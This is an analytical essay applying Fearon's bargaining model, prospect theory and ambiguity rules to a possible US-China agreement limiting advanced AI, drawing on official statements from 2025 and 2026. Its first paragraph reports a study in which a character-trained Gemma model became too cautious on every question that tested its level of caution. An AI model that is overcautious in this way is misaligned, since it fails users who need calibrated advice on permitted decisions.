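It is unclear how much such training would affect advice. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to follow a written description of a risk-averse character. In the two models from Google's Gemma family, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about saving lives or another user's money. That may be good for advisers, since an AI could be cautious with its own resources and still follow its user's attitude to risk.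 But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. A government would have to test its adviser on the decisions the government faces.

### Could the state pay the leader to settle?

A leader who would lose office after any compromise would accept one if his country offered him something in return, such as immunity from prosecution or a comfortable retirement. War is so wasteful that the country would often be better off making this offer than fighting.

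The leader has to believe the promise, though. As Goemans and Fey explain, citizens would be better off if they could commit to not punishing a leader who started at a disadvantage, but after a bad outcome they have no reason to keep him. This commitment problem is within one country, so even an unbreakable treaty with the rival would not solve it. A new government can repeal an immunity law. But a leader paid in advance could take the money and fight anyway.

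The promise does not have to be fully credible. If the compensation is worth as much to the leader as his office, and he has a 30 percent chance of winning the war, he settles if he thinks his country is more than 30 percent likely to keep the promise. A leader with a lower chance of winning would accept a less credible promise. Compensating the leader would have been of limited use in Germany, where a whole ruling class feared for its privileges and some of its members feared for their lives.

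Compensation may be easier to arrange for the head of an AI firm. A government could contract to pay the firm for accepting a limit on development, and the firm could enforce the agreement in court. The firm's board could then rewrite the executive's options to pay out if the firm complied, too.

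## How prospect theory changes the choice between settling and fighting

The losing leader in Goemans and Fey's model gambles because only a better result can save his job. Prospect theory describes a similar pattern that psychologists have found in people with no job at stake, who will often take a risk to avoid a loss when they would not take the same risk to make a gain. If leaders behave the same way, whether they settle depends partly on how much of the prize each of them already regards as their own.

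### The four parts of the theory

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman revised a theory of choice they had first published in 1979. Under the new version, cumulative prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with.

The second part is loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Participants in their experiment would accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars only if they could win about 202. The third is diminishing sensitivity. Each further dollar matters a little less the further a person already is from the reference point, so losing a second 50 dollars hurts less than losing the first. This makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble over losses. One formula covers both parts:

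$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for a gain } (x \ge 0) \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for a loss } (x < 0) \end{cases}$$

The 2.25 measures loss aversion and the exponent measures diminishing sensitivity. Both are median estimates for 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and guaranteed sums.

The last part is probability weighting. People multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, which differs from its probability $p$:

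$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left[p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right]^{1/\gamma}}$$

The median $\gamma$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At these values, a 5 percent chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.13, while an even chance has a weight of only 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. If both possible outcomes are losses, the worse one gets the weight from the formula and the other gets 1 minus that weight, so at even odds the weights are 0.454 and 0.546.

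### When both sides count from an even split

In the 100-dollar example, a fight costs each player 20 dollars, so the winner ends up 80 dollars ahead and the loser 20 dollars behind. If both players think of 50 dollars as theirs, an even split is neither a gain nor a loss, and the fight is an even chance of gaining 30 dollars or losing 70.

Without probability weighting, the gain is worth $30^{0.88} \approx 19.9$ and the loss is worth $-2.25 \times 70^{0.88} \approx -94.6$. The fight is worth about −37.3, which is as bad as losing 24 dollars for certain. Each player would accept 26 dollars instead of fighting, so the bargaining range runs from 26 to 74 dollars, compared with 30 to 70 for risk-neutral players. With probability weighting, it runs from 28 to 72.

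Loss aversion widens the range of acceptable divisions because a fight risks something each player already counts as its own. If fighting were free, the even split would be the only division acceptable to both players if they were risk-neutral, but these two loss-averse players would both prefer anything from 38 to 62 dollars to a fight.

### When both sides count from the whole prize

Now suppose that each player regards all 100 dollars as rightfully theirs. An even split is a loss of 50 dollars. The winner of a fight still loses the 20 dollars it cost, and the loser is 120 dollars short. The two options are worth

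$$\text{even split: } -2.25 \times 50^{0.88} \qquad \text{fight: } -2.25 \times \frac{20^{0.88} + 120^{0.88}}{2}$$

The 2.25 appears on both sides and cancels out, because every outcome, including settling, is a loss. That leaves 31.3 to compare with 40.8, so both players still prefer the even split. The range has narrowed a little, to between 32 and 68 dollars.

Diminishing sensitivity favours the fight, but at this price the cost of fighting outweighs it. To find the cost $c$ at which the two options are equally bad, we solve

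$$c^{0.88} + (100 + c)^{0.88} = 2 \times 50^{0.88} \approx 62.5$$

The answer is about 3.70 dollars, where the left side is 3.2 + 59.4. If fighting costs less than this, both players would rather fight than split the money evenly, and no other division can satisfy both. Probability weighting raises the limit, because it reduces the weight on the worse loss:

$$0.546\,c^{0.88} + 0.454\,(100 + c)^{0.88} = 50^{0.88} \approx 31.3$$

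Now $c$ is about 7.85 dollars. These limits scale with the prize, so they are roughly 4 and 8 percent of it. In the example with a 1,000-dollar prize, costs of 20 dollars each are 2 percent of the prize, well below both limits.

This preference for risk is much weaker than some of those considered earlier. For the choice between a certain half of the prize and a gamble for all or nothing, an exponent of 0.88 over losses has the same effect as a $\rho$ of about 1.13. The preference matters only because even a slight one can eliminate the bargaining range when fighting would destroy little value.

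The table compares several reference points at even odds, with probability weighting included.

| What both players count from | Acceptable shares if a fight costs each 20 dollars | Acceptable shares if it costs each 2 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no reference point | 30 to 70 | 48 to 52 |
| Nothing | 7 to 93 | 33 to 67 |
| 50 dollars | 28 to 72 | 38 to 62 |
| 75 dollars | 38 to 62 | 49 to 51 |
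| The whole 100 dollars | 37 to 63 | None, since each wants at least 57 |

### What the participants' answers imply at other odds

The formulas smooth over the data, so we can check their results against participants' actual answers. Tversky and Kahneman report the median sum that participants considered equivalent to various chances of winning or losing 100 dollars. A 75 percent chance of winning, for example, was worth 52 dollars, and a 25 percent chance of losing was as bad as a certain loss of 23.50 dollars. If a fight costs nothing, we can use these sums to calculate the smallest share that each of two rivals would accept.

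| A's chance of winning | Smallest shares if both count from nothing | Smallest shares if both count from the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A 36, B 36 (total 72) | A 58, B 58 (total 116) |
| 75% | A 52, B 25 (total 77) | A 76.50, B 37 (total 113.50) |
| 95% | A 78, B 14 (total 92) | A 92, B 16 (total 108) |

A settlement exists when the total is 100 or less. This holds at all three odds if both rivals use nothing as their reference point, and at none of them if both use the whole prize. The total is furthest from 100 when the rivals are evenly matched, as it was for rivals with a common $\rho$ above 1.

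Settlement can still fail when the odds are lopsided. A rival with a 5 percent chance of winning a 100-dollar prize demands about 16 dollars, roughly three times its fair share. It does so under either reference point, because people give too much weight to small chances of escaping a loss as well as to small chances of a gain. The strong side can accept this demand if it thinks in terms of gains. If it counts the whole prize as its own, it wants 92 dollars, which leaves only 8 for the rival.

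### Butler's four reference points

Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, combined Fearon's model with Tversky and Kahneman's value function and a weighting function. He compared four types of reference point: one based on power, one based on equity, several variants of the status quo, and an extreme type he calls "I-want-it-all". Each side's bargaining behaviour depended on both its own type and its rival's. Butler found that bargaining could fail even under complete and perfect information.

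Under the 1992 estimates, whether the players can settle depends on the combination of their reference points. With even odds and a fighting cost of 2 dollars each, no settlement is possible if both players measure outcomes against winning everything. If one of them measures against an even split instead, that player accepts as little as 38 dollars, and the other can receive anything from 57 to 62. A small part of this range would remain even if fighting were free. As in the earlier calculations with a risk-neutral rival, the player with the more modest expectations makes settlement possible but receives less than half.

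Power and equity imply the same reference point only when the odds are even. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 dollars. A has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight and measures its gains and losses from 80 dollars, while B thinks an even split is fair and measures from 50. Together they feel entitled to 130 dollars, but they can still settle. If a fight would cost each of them 2 dollars, A would accept as little as 68 dollars and B as little as 23. A risk-neutral A would hold out for 78. A accepts less because it fears losing the 80 dollars it counts as its own, all of which a fight would put at risk.

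### Maresca's two propositions

Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, derived more general results by adding prospect theory to Fearon's model. His first proposition applies when each side measures outcomes against the one it prefers, winning the whole prize. If the two sides have any diminishing sensitivity or any distortion of probabilities, there are positive costs of war at which no settlement exists. In Fearon's original model, a settlement exists whenever the costs of war are positive.

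Maresca first proves that if war cost nothing, the smallest shares the two sides would accept would add up to more than the whole. These shares change gradually as costs rise, so they still add up to more than the whole when costs are positive but small enough.

Maresca points out that the diminishing-sensitivity result is unsurprising, because any two risk-seeking sides could produce it, but the probability-weighting result is new. Suppose two rivals value each dollar equally but weight probabilities as the participants did. Both know the odds are even, but each gives losing everything a weight of only 0.454. Each therefore treats a fight that costs nothing as a loss of about 45 dollars and demands 55. They act like two governments that are both slightly too optimistic about winning, but better intelligence wouldn't help, because their beliefs about the odds are already correct.

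His second proposition applies to any reference points. As two of the three biases (loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting) become extreme, the smallest settlement a side will accept moves towards its reference point. If the two sides' reference points add up to more than the whole prize, strong enough biases will therefore leave no settlement that both sides would accept, as long as the harm war does to each side is less than the value of its preferred outcome.

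With the 1992 estimates and even odds, a fight that costs nothing beats an even split only if each player's reference point is above about 75 dollars, or about 83 without probability weighting. Two players who each feel entitled to 60 dollars can therefore still settle. Extreme parameter values are also not always meaningful. One of Maresca's illustrations uses a $\gamma$ of 0.2, at which the weighting formula gives a 10 percent chance slightly more weight than a 50 percent chance.

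Maresca's treatment of the costs of war also makes conflict look easier to produce. In one of his examples, war costs each side 0.3, and the two sides can settle if A has a 10 percent chance of winning but not if A has a 40 percent chance. He suggests that such a shift in the odds could help predict when wars start. But he subtracts the costs after applying loss aversion, which doubles losses in this example, so losing the whole prize is worth −2 while the war's cost stays at 0.3. If the cost is treated as a loss of 30 percent of the prize and valued like any other loss, both sides would accept a settlement giving A anywhere from about 21 to 64 percent of the prize, even when A has a 40 percent chance of winning.

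This explains why loss aversion narrows the range in Maresca's model but cancels out in the 100-dollar example. His model may suit cases where leaders keep the costs of war separate from the prize, or where those costs fall mostly on other people. It fits less well if a leader also feels the war's deaths and damage as losses.

### Why two sides that both feel they are losing struggle to settle

Jack Levy, a political scientist whose work Maresca cites, argued in the 1990s that two sides find it hardest to settle when both feel they are losing. Each then sees concessions as a further loss and fighting as a chance to avoid one. *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that also links prospect theory's value function to costly escalation.

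Both sides can see themselves as losing, even when one side's loss is the other's gain, if people get used to gains faster than they accept losses. Suppose that two rivals each hold 50 dollars, and A seizes 30 from B. A soon regards 80 dollars as its own, but B still regards 50 as its own. However they divide the 100 dollars, their shortfalls now add up to 30.

If a fight would cost each of them 2 dollars at even odds, B would rather fight than accept the new division. A would narrowly prefer fighting to returning the 30 dollars, because it wants at least 51. They could agree on 55 for A and 45 for B, though both would be disappointed. Levy's argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but with the 1992 estimates, two disappointed sides can still settle unless fighting is cheap and both expected most of the prize.

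Relative power is somewhat different. If both sides measure gains and losses from today's balance, their reference points add up to exactly 100%, so any change is a gain for one side and a loss for the other. In Movsisyan's model of such rivals (*The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, 2021), a side that expects to lose power becomes more willing to take risks and also cares more about the future. Movsisyan treats these as rational preferences that depend on the situation rather than as mistakes.

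Suppose that rivals are bargaining over something that itself provides power, such as strategic territory. Using the standard model, Fearon concluded in 1996 that the weaker side should keep giving up small pieces, even if this eventually eliminates it, provided that each piece shifts the balance only slightly. Movsisyan objects that even minor territorial concessions are very hard to obtain without force. This would be easier to explain if a side became more resolute as it lost.

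Such resolve need not cause a war by itself. Suppose that A expects to gain power and is risk-averse, with a $\rho$ of 0.5, while B expects to lose power and has a $\rho$ of 2. At even odds and with costs of 0.2, A would accept as little as 9 percent of the prize and B as little as 55 percent, so A's share can range from 9 to 45 percent. The range has shifted in B's favour and no longer includes an equal split. A can still settle, but demanding half because the odds are even would start a war.

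### Changing what the other side counts as a loss

Maresca concludes that changing the parties' reference points may sometimes prevent war better than sharing information or strengthening commitments. Kanner (2004), in *Framing and the Role of the Second Actor*, describes how a rival might do this during bargaining by manipulating the assumptions and beliefs that an actor's frame of reference depends on.

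Each side wants the other to lower its reference point. When fighting costs 2 dollars, a player whose reference point is the whole prize can settle with a rival whose reference point is 50 dollars, and the player then gets at least 57 dollars and the rival at most 43. Each side therefore has a reason to talk as if the whole prize were already its own, and a leader who does this in public may convince his own citizens. A mediator who could lower both reference points at once would avoid the problem, since two players with reference points of 50 dollars can agree on any split that gives each of them between 38 and 62 dollars.

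Reference points also affect whether drawing lots could replace a war. Two players who both take the whole prize as their reference point would still rather draw lots than fight at the same odds, but it is harder to make the loser abide by the result.

Suppose the loser of a draw for 100 dollars can still fight for the money at a cost of 20 dollars. A risk-neutral loser would accept the result if its chance of winning the fight fell to 20 percent. A loser who still measures gains and losses from 100 dollars feels it has lost all of it and overweights any small chance of getting it back, so with the 1992 estimates its chance of winning would have to fall to about 7 percent. If it came to terms with the result and measured from zero, a fall to about 37 percent would be enough. An agreement to draw lots would therefore be most fragile immediately after the draw, and might become easier to enforce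 over time.

### Whether choices that depend on framing count as rational

By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a certain gain of 100 dollars is as attractive as a 71 percent chance of gaining 200, and a certain loss of 100 is as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing 200. If rivals could divide a prize equally, a leader who starts from nothing and sees half the prize as a gain would give it up only for at least a 71 percent chance of winning all of it. If the same leader starts from the whole prize and sees half as a loss, a 36 percent chance is enough. An adviser could therefore reverse the decision just by describing the settlement as a loss instead of a gain.

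Fearon could fairly defend his theorem by replying that he asked why rational states fight, and that people whose choices depend on how the options are described are not fully rational. Tversky and Kahneman themselves present prospect theory as an account of how people choose, not how they should. But this defence does not help predict whether two actual governments will settle, and a war between leaders with these habits is as destructive as any other.

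The objection also applies to only part of the theory. If the reference point stays fixed and people use the true probabilities, loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity just bend the utility curve into an S shape. A leader who really values half the prize less because he had expected all of it is not necessarily making a mistake. Such a curve produces the limit of 3.70 dollars, and probability weighting, which is harder to defend as rational, raises it to 7.85.

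### Whether the reference point explains too much

A more damaging complaint is that analysts can choose the reference point after they know what happened. They can then explain either outcome, saying that a government fought to avoid a loss or settled to protect a gain. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists, so their formulas cannot determine which reference point a leader will use.

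One remedy is to look for the reference point in what governments say before they decide. Another, Butler's approach, is to work out what follows from several possible reference points instead of choosing one. Some conclusions hold for all of them. With the 1992 estimates and even odds, both players do better with an even split than by fighting, whatever the reference point, if fighting costs each at least 10 percent of the prize. If it costs less, the choice between peace and war can depend on the reference point. The complaint is therefore most serious when the prize is large and the costs of fighting are small relative to it, which could be true of a contest over advanced AI.

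The estimates come from students choosing between sums of money, mostly a few hundred dollars or less. Nobody knows whether 0.88 and 2.25 apply to a president's decisions about national power. A smaller exponent would make losing sides more willing to gamble. At 0.7, the limit on the cost of fighting would be about 8 percent of the prize even without probability weighting.

### Whether groups correct their leaders

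Small groups make many foreign policy decisions, and a cabinet might notice that its leader is gambling to avoid admitting a loss. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used three large group experiments to test whether groups are less prone than individuals to several biases, including risk-seeking over losses. The groups were about as biased as individuals.

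This is less surprising if the members share a reference point. Ministers who all believe their country owns the whole prize will see a given settlement as the same loss, and discussing it may not give any of them a reason to measure it differently. A group is more likely to help if some members start from another reference point and the leader lets them describe the settlement in their own terms.

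## What governments treat as a gain or a loss in the AI contest

To apply prospect theory to the United States and China, we need to know what each government already counts as its own. Official texts give some clues, but a stated aim is not necessarily a reference point. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win a million dollars but doesn't feel a million dollars poorer when the ticket loses. A government is more likely to treat a compromise as a loss if it expects to win or thinks it is already entitled to victory.

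### American aims: dominance, or keeping the lead

The Trump administration has described winning the AI race as a hope, an expectation and an entitlement. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House writes in the introduction that the race "is America's to win", and promises on the government's *AI Action Plan* website that "our Nation will win". An official who believed all this would count a draw as a loss.

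But officials also describe the lead as something the country already has. In their summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, they call the United States the current leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and want to turn this advantage into a lasting alliance. Trump's January 2025 executive order, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, aimed to "sustain and enhance" American dominance. "Sustain" suggests a reference point at today's lead, while "enhance" suggests one above it.

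When Trump refused to slow AI development in September 2026, he spoke mainly of keeping the lead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports Trump's reply that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way". The question was whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, and he was worried about giving up the American advantage. His answer is therefore little evidence of how he would see a slowdown that China had to join.

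This aim has not changed since. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world. In December the force met AI companies to discuss internal safety teams and outside auditors, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). So the administration accepts some safety measures, as long as they don't threaten the lead.

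### Chinese aims: catching up, equality and shared benefit

In its 2017 plan for AI, China's State Council aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government has since put more emphasis on cooperation. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, it published a plan for global AI governance that described AI as a potential public good for all countries.

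President Xi Jinping has mostly talked about control and economic benefits. On his visit to Washington in September 2026, he said that AI should stay under human control and benefit the population, while Trump wrote that the technology should be left as it is, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026). At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that November, Xi called AI and the digital economy engines of growth and urged other governments to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

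A third theme is equality. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed the results of the September summit in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The first is a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the White House used the same words in its fact sheet. This phrase describes relations in general and doesn't commit either government to equal shares of AI, but it would give Beijing a reason to object to a treaty that made it permanently second.

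### One dialogue with two names

The two presidents also agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claims both leaders agreed to use the new term, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Xinhua's list mentions no such agreement.

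Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. His stated reason is that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The term is therefore weak evidence that he sees AI as a prize only one country can win.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but warned against illusions about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or who would check compliance.

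These agreements are easy to accept whatever the two governments use as reference points. An incident channel does not reduce either country's computing power, and both armies would follow the same rule about human involvement. A limit on what each country may build would be much harder to accept.

### Who would see a freeze as a loss?

Suppose the United States is one year ahead of China and the two governments agree to limit how capable their AI systems become. They could choose a standstill, in which each country stops where it is and the American lead becomes permanent. Or they could set a common ceiling at the level the United States has already reached, which would allow China to catch up.

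A government that sees a freeze as a loss should be more willing to gamble on continued competition. The table shows which freezes would be losses under the official aims, based only on the countries' relative positions.

| What the government counts from | Standstill | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States: future dominance | Loss | Larger loss |
| United States: today's lead | No change | Loss |
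| China: future leadership | Loss | Smaller loss |
| China: equality | Loss | No change |
| China: its present position | No change | Gain |

If Washington measures gains and losses from today's one-year lead and Beijing measures them from equality, their shortfalls add up to one year under any agreement. A standstill keeps the lead in place, so the whole shortfall falls on China. A ceiling lets China catch up, so it falls on the United States. If China may close half of the gap, each side is six months short. By the estimates in the previous section, two disappointed sides can still settle, unless fighting would do them little harm and both expected most of the prize.

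A standstill would be easier to agree on if Beijing measured gains and losses from its present position, or from a worse one. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in the American magazine of that name, describes a consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return when Trump leaves office, if not before. China's strategy is to secure what it can until then. A government that expects harsher restrictions in two years might see a standstill as a gain if the United States also promised not to add any.

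Both governments want economic growth from AI, so a freeze could be a loss for each. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution and was already bringing prosperity to people around the world, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Under a freeze, a leader who already counts on growth from future systems would lose it. The loss may be smaller for a leader who, like Xi in his Shenzhen speech, emphasises wider use of AI in existing industries, because companies could keep adopting today's systems.

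Safety concerns could reverse these predictions. If both leaders expect the next systems to be dangerous, they would compare a freeze with a future worse than today, and both could see the freeze as a gain. Xi's language about human control is compatible with this view. Trump's description of the technology as "almost completely good" is harder to reconcile with it.

### What the dispute over chips adds

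On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Loss aversion would predict this threat if Beijing counted the access its firms already had as its own. But any government, loss-averse or not, might threaten retaliation to get the rule changed.

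Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips the United States will license for sale to them. Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own, though he also says China is probably many years behind. If he is right about the reason, Beijing wants independence from American suppliers more than it wants their products, and an offer of more chips would not make up for a limit on its own development.

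Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best available. China would gain computing power, and the United States would still have better chips. Both governments could call this a gain if they measured computing power, but China would still rank behind the United States.

### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argues that the rhetoric of an "AI race" distorts reality. Rendall and colleagues cite him on how this narrative took hold in the United States. In one of their examples, a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that the country start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. They conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and warn Washington against provoking it into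 a race.

Technology companies can benefit from this narrative. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta against its Chinese competitors. A similar narrative also appears in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, where the people in charge keep developing more capable AI because they think they will otherwise lose catastrophically to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical commentary, calls the scenario speculative science fiction.

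Others treat the race as a fact. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the action plan as a way to beat China. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. American officials have reported cyberattacks that used some Chinese AI tools.

The two camps are partly talking about different contests. China's 2017 targets and its effort to build its own chips are good evidence that it wants to lead, or at least not to depend on others, but weak evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, which is the contest that might end in a decisive strategic advantage. The difference matters for a settlement because, if China mainly wants productive industries and secure supplies, the United States could offer it those things and still keep a lead in the most capable systems.

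The rhetoric can do harm even if it is wrong about China. It may lead American voters to count victory as theirs. If Chinese leaders respond by speeding up to avoid falling behind, the rhetoric's description of China becomes true.

### How much official language can tell us

Talk of dominance may be a bargaining move, and it varies with the audience. Trump told American reporters that whoever wins AI wins, but two months later, in China, he talked about prosperity for everyone.

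Even the wording is sometimes in doubt. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump rejected "globalist" regulation at the Shenzhen meeting, while IANS, citing White House press pool reports, says he rejected "robust" regulation. Rejecting "globalist" regulation would leave room for strict American rules and perhaps for a bargain between two governments, while rejecting "robust" regulation would rule out much more.

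Officials in the same government also disagree. Bessent was reportedly frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips, whereas Trump, asked about divisions in his administration just before his trip, said that one shouldn't insult China before arriving. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing knows about these divisions and should negotiate with the friendlier officials. If U.S. officials have different reference points, whether the United States treats a settlement as a loss depends on which of them are negotiating.

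The most serious limit is that beliefs can explain these statements as well as preferences can. When Trump refused a slowdown, he said that critics were warning of "things that won't happen" and that winning would help to deal with the risks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies consider the warnings overblown or self-serving. A president who thinks this is not knowingly accepting a gamble, so his refusal is not evidence that he likes risk or is trying to avoid a loss. He might also like the idea of a joint freeze but doubt that China would comply.

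We would learn more from his response to a concrete offer. If Washington turned down a standstill it could verify, neither fear of cheating nor fear of losing the lead would explain the refusal well. It would be more likely that the administration counted future dominance or growth as its own.

### Could both governments present a settlement as a gain?

The dialogue with two names is a small example of how they might. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term, and Xinhua could report the same talks without it. Neither had to correct the other, because the agreement did not divide anything between the two countries. A treaty limiting computing power would contain numbers, and each country's citizens could read the other government's version of them.

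The two governments could also postpone the question of who ends up ahead. They have already done this in trade by extending a truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A renewable pause on more capable systems would let Trump say that America was still winning and Xi say that China had not accepted second place. Over time, both might get used to the pause and measure gains and losses from it. But a side that expected the pause to end would prepare for that day, and its preparations might look like cheating.

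A third possibility is to add gains in other areas. The September summit also produced lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Loss aversion makes such exchanges harder if leaders judge each issue separately rather than the package as a whole, because they then need a trade benefit about twice the size of a concession on AI.

The most ambitious approach would measure success by security instead of rank. In November the two governments promised an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a term from nuclear deterrence. A country that can retaliate after any attack doesn't need as many warheads as its rival to be safe. If the same were true of AI, the United States could keep its lead and China could still feel secure, so neither would have to count the settlement as a loss.

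However, this would work only if the leader's AI could not disarm the other side. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect advanced AI to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat even efforts directed by a superintelligence. If Beijing agreed, it could treat an American lead as a matter of prestige and money. Otherwise, a standstill that left it a year behind would threaten its survival, however the standstill was presented.

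## When the odds of victory are unknown

Governments may have no good estimate of who would win a war fought with highly advanced AI, because no such war has taken place. The calculations so far used a single known probability, such as 50 percent. If governments know only that A's chance of winning is between 30 and 70 percent, whether they settle also depends on how they react to not knowing the exact odds.

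### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described how people choose when they don't know the odds. In the best-known version of the problem, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known ratio. According to EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox*, Ellsberg put such questions to some of the leading economists of the time, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu.

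No single probability can explain this preference. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn seems to think red has less than an even chance in the other urn. If she would also rather bet on black from the known urn, she seems to think the same of black, and the two chances then add up to less than 100 percent. Ellsberg still considered the behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple rule could describe it.

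An ambiguity-seeking person prefers the unknown urn whichever colour she bets on, and so acts as if the chances of the two colours added up to more than 100 percent. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, report that a minority of people in experiments behave like this. Seeking ambiguity is different from seeking risk, so the same person can be ambiguity-seeking and risk-averse.

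### Two rules for choosing without odds

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, proposed a rule for people who avoid ambiguity. The decision-maker considers a set $P$ of probabilities possible and values each option $f$ by its expected utility under the least favourable of them:

$$V(f) = \min_{\pi \in P} E_{\pi}[u(f)]$$

Suppose a risk-neutral person knows that the second urn contains between 30 and 70 red balls. Whichever colour she bets on, there may be only 30 balls of it, so under maxmin she values the bet at 30 dollars, compared with 50 dollars for a bet on the known urn.

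Alpha-maxmin also takes the most favourable probability into account:

$$V_{\alpha}(f) = \alpha \min_{\pi \in P} E_{\pi}[u(f)] + (1-\alpha) \max_{\pi \in P} E_{\pi}[u(f)]$$

The rule is the same as maxmin when $\alpha$ is 1. The bet on the second urn is worth 50 dollars when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 60 when it is 0.25, and 70 when it is 0. Chen, Katuscak and Ozdenoren (2007) use the rule to study auctions and value it because it covers people who love ambiguity as well as people who avoid it. *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2019) instead uses the smooth ambiguity model, in which a person assigns a probability to each possible set of odds and can dislike the differences between them strongly or mildly.

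### When both sides plan for the worst

Suppose that A and B are risk-neutral, that war would cost each of them 10 percent of the prize's value, and that both know only that A's chance of winning is between 30 and 70 percent. Under maxmin, each side plans for its worst case, a 30 percent chance of victory, and so values war at 20 percent of the prize. Both therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gives A between 20 and 80 percent of the prize. If they knew that the odds were even, the range would be only 40 to 60 percent.

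With $l$ for the lowest chance they consider possible and $h$ for the highest, the bargaining range runs from $l - c_A$ to $h + c_B$. Its width is

$$(h - l) + c_A + c_B$$

so not knowing the odds widens the range by exactly the width of the interval. The literature on war does not seem to contain a version of Fearon's model with an interval of odds. This result and the ones below are simple calculations from the two rules, not published theorems.

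Planning for the worst also offsets a liking for risk. Two rivals who value shares by the power function and face costs of 0.1 each can settle only up to a $\rho$ of 1.32 when they know the odds are even. If they know only that the odds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they follow maxmin, they can settle up to a $\rho$ of about 2.32.

The rule looks less sensible when the interval is very wide. If two governments each think their chance of victory could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, under the rule each would rather hand over the whole prize than fight. Few governments would surrender everything because they could not estimate the odds, which suggests that real governments consider a narrower interval or give some weight to better outcomes.

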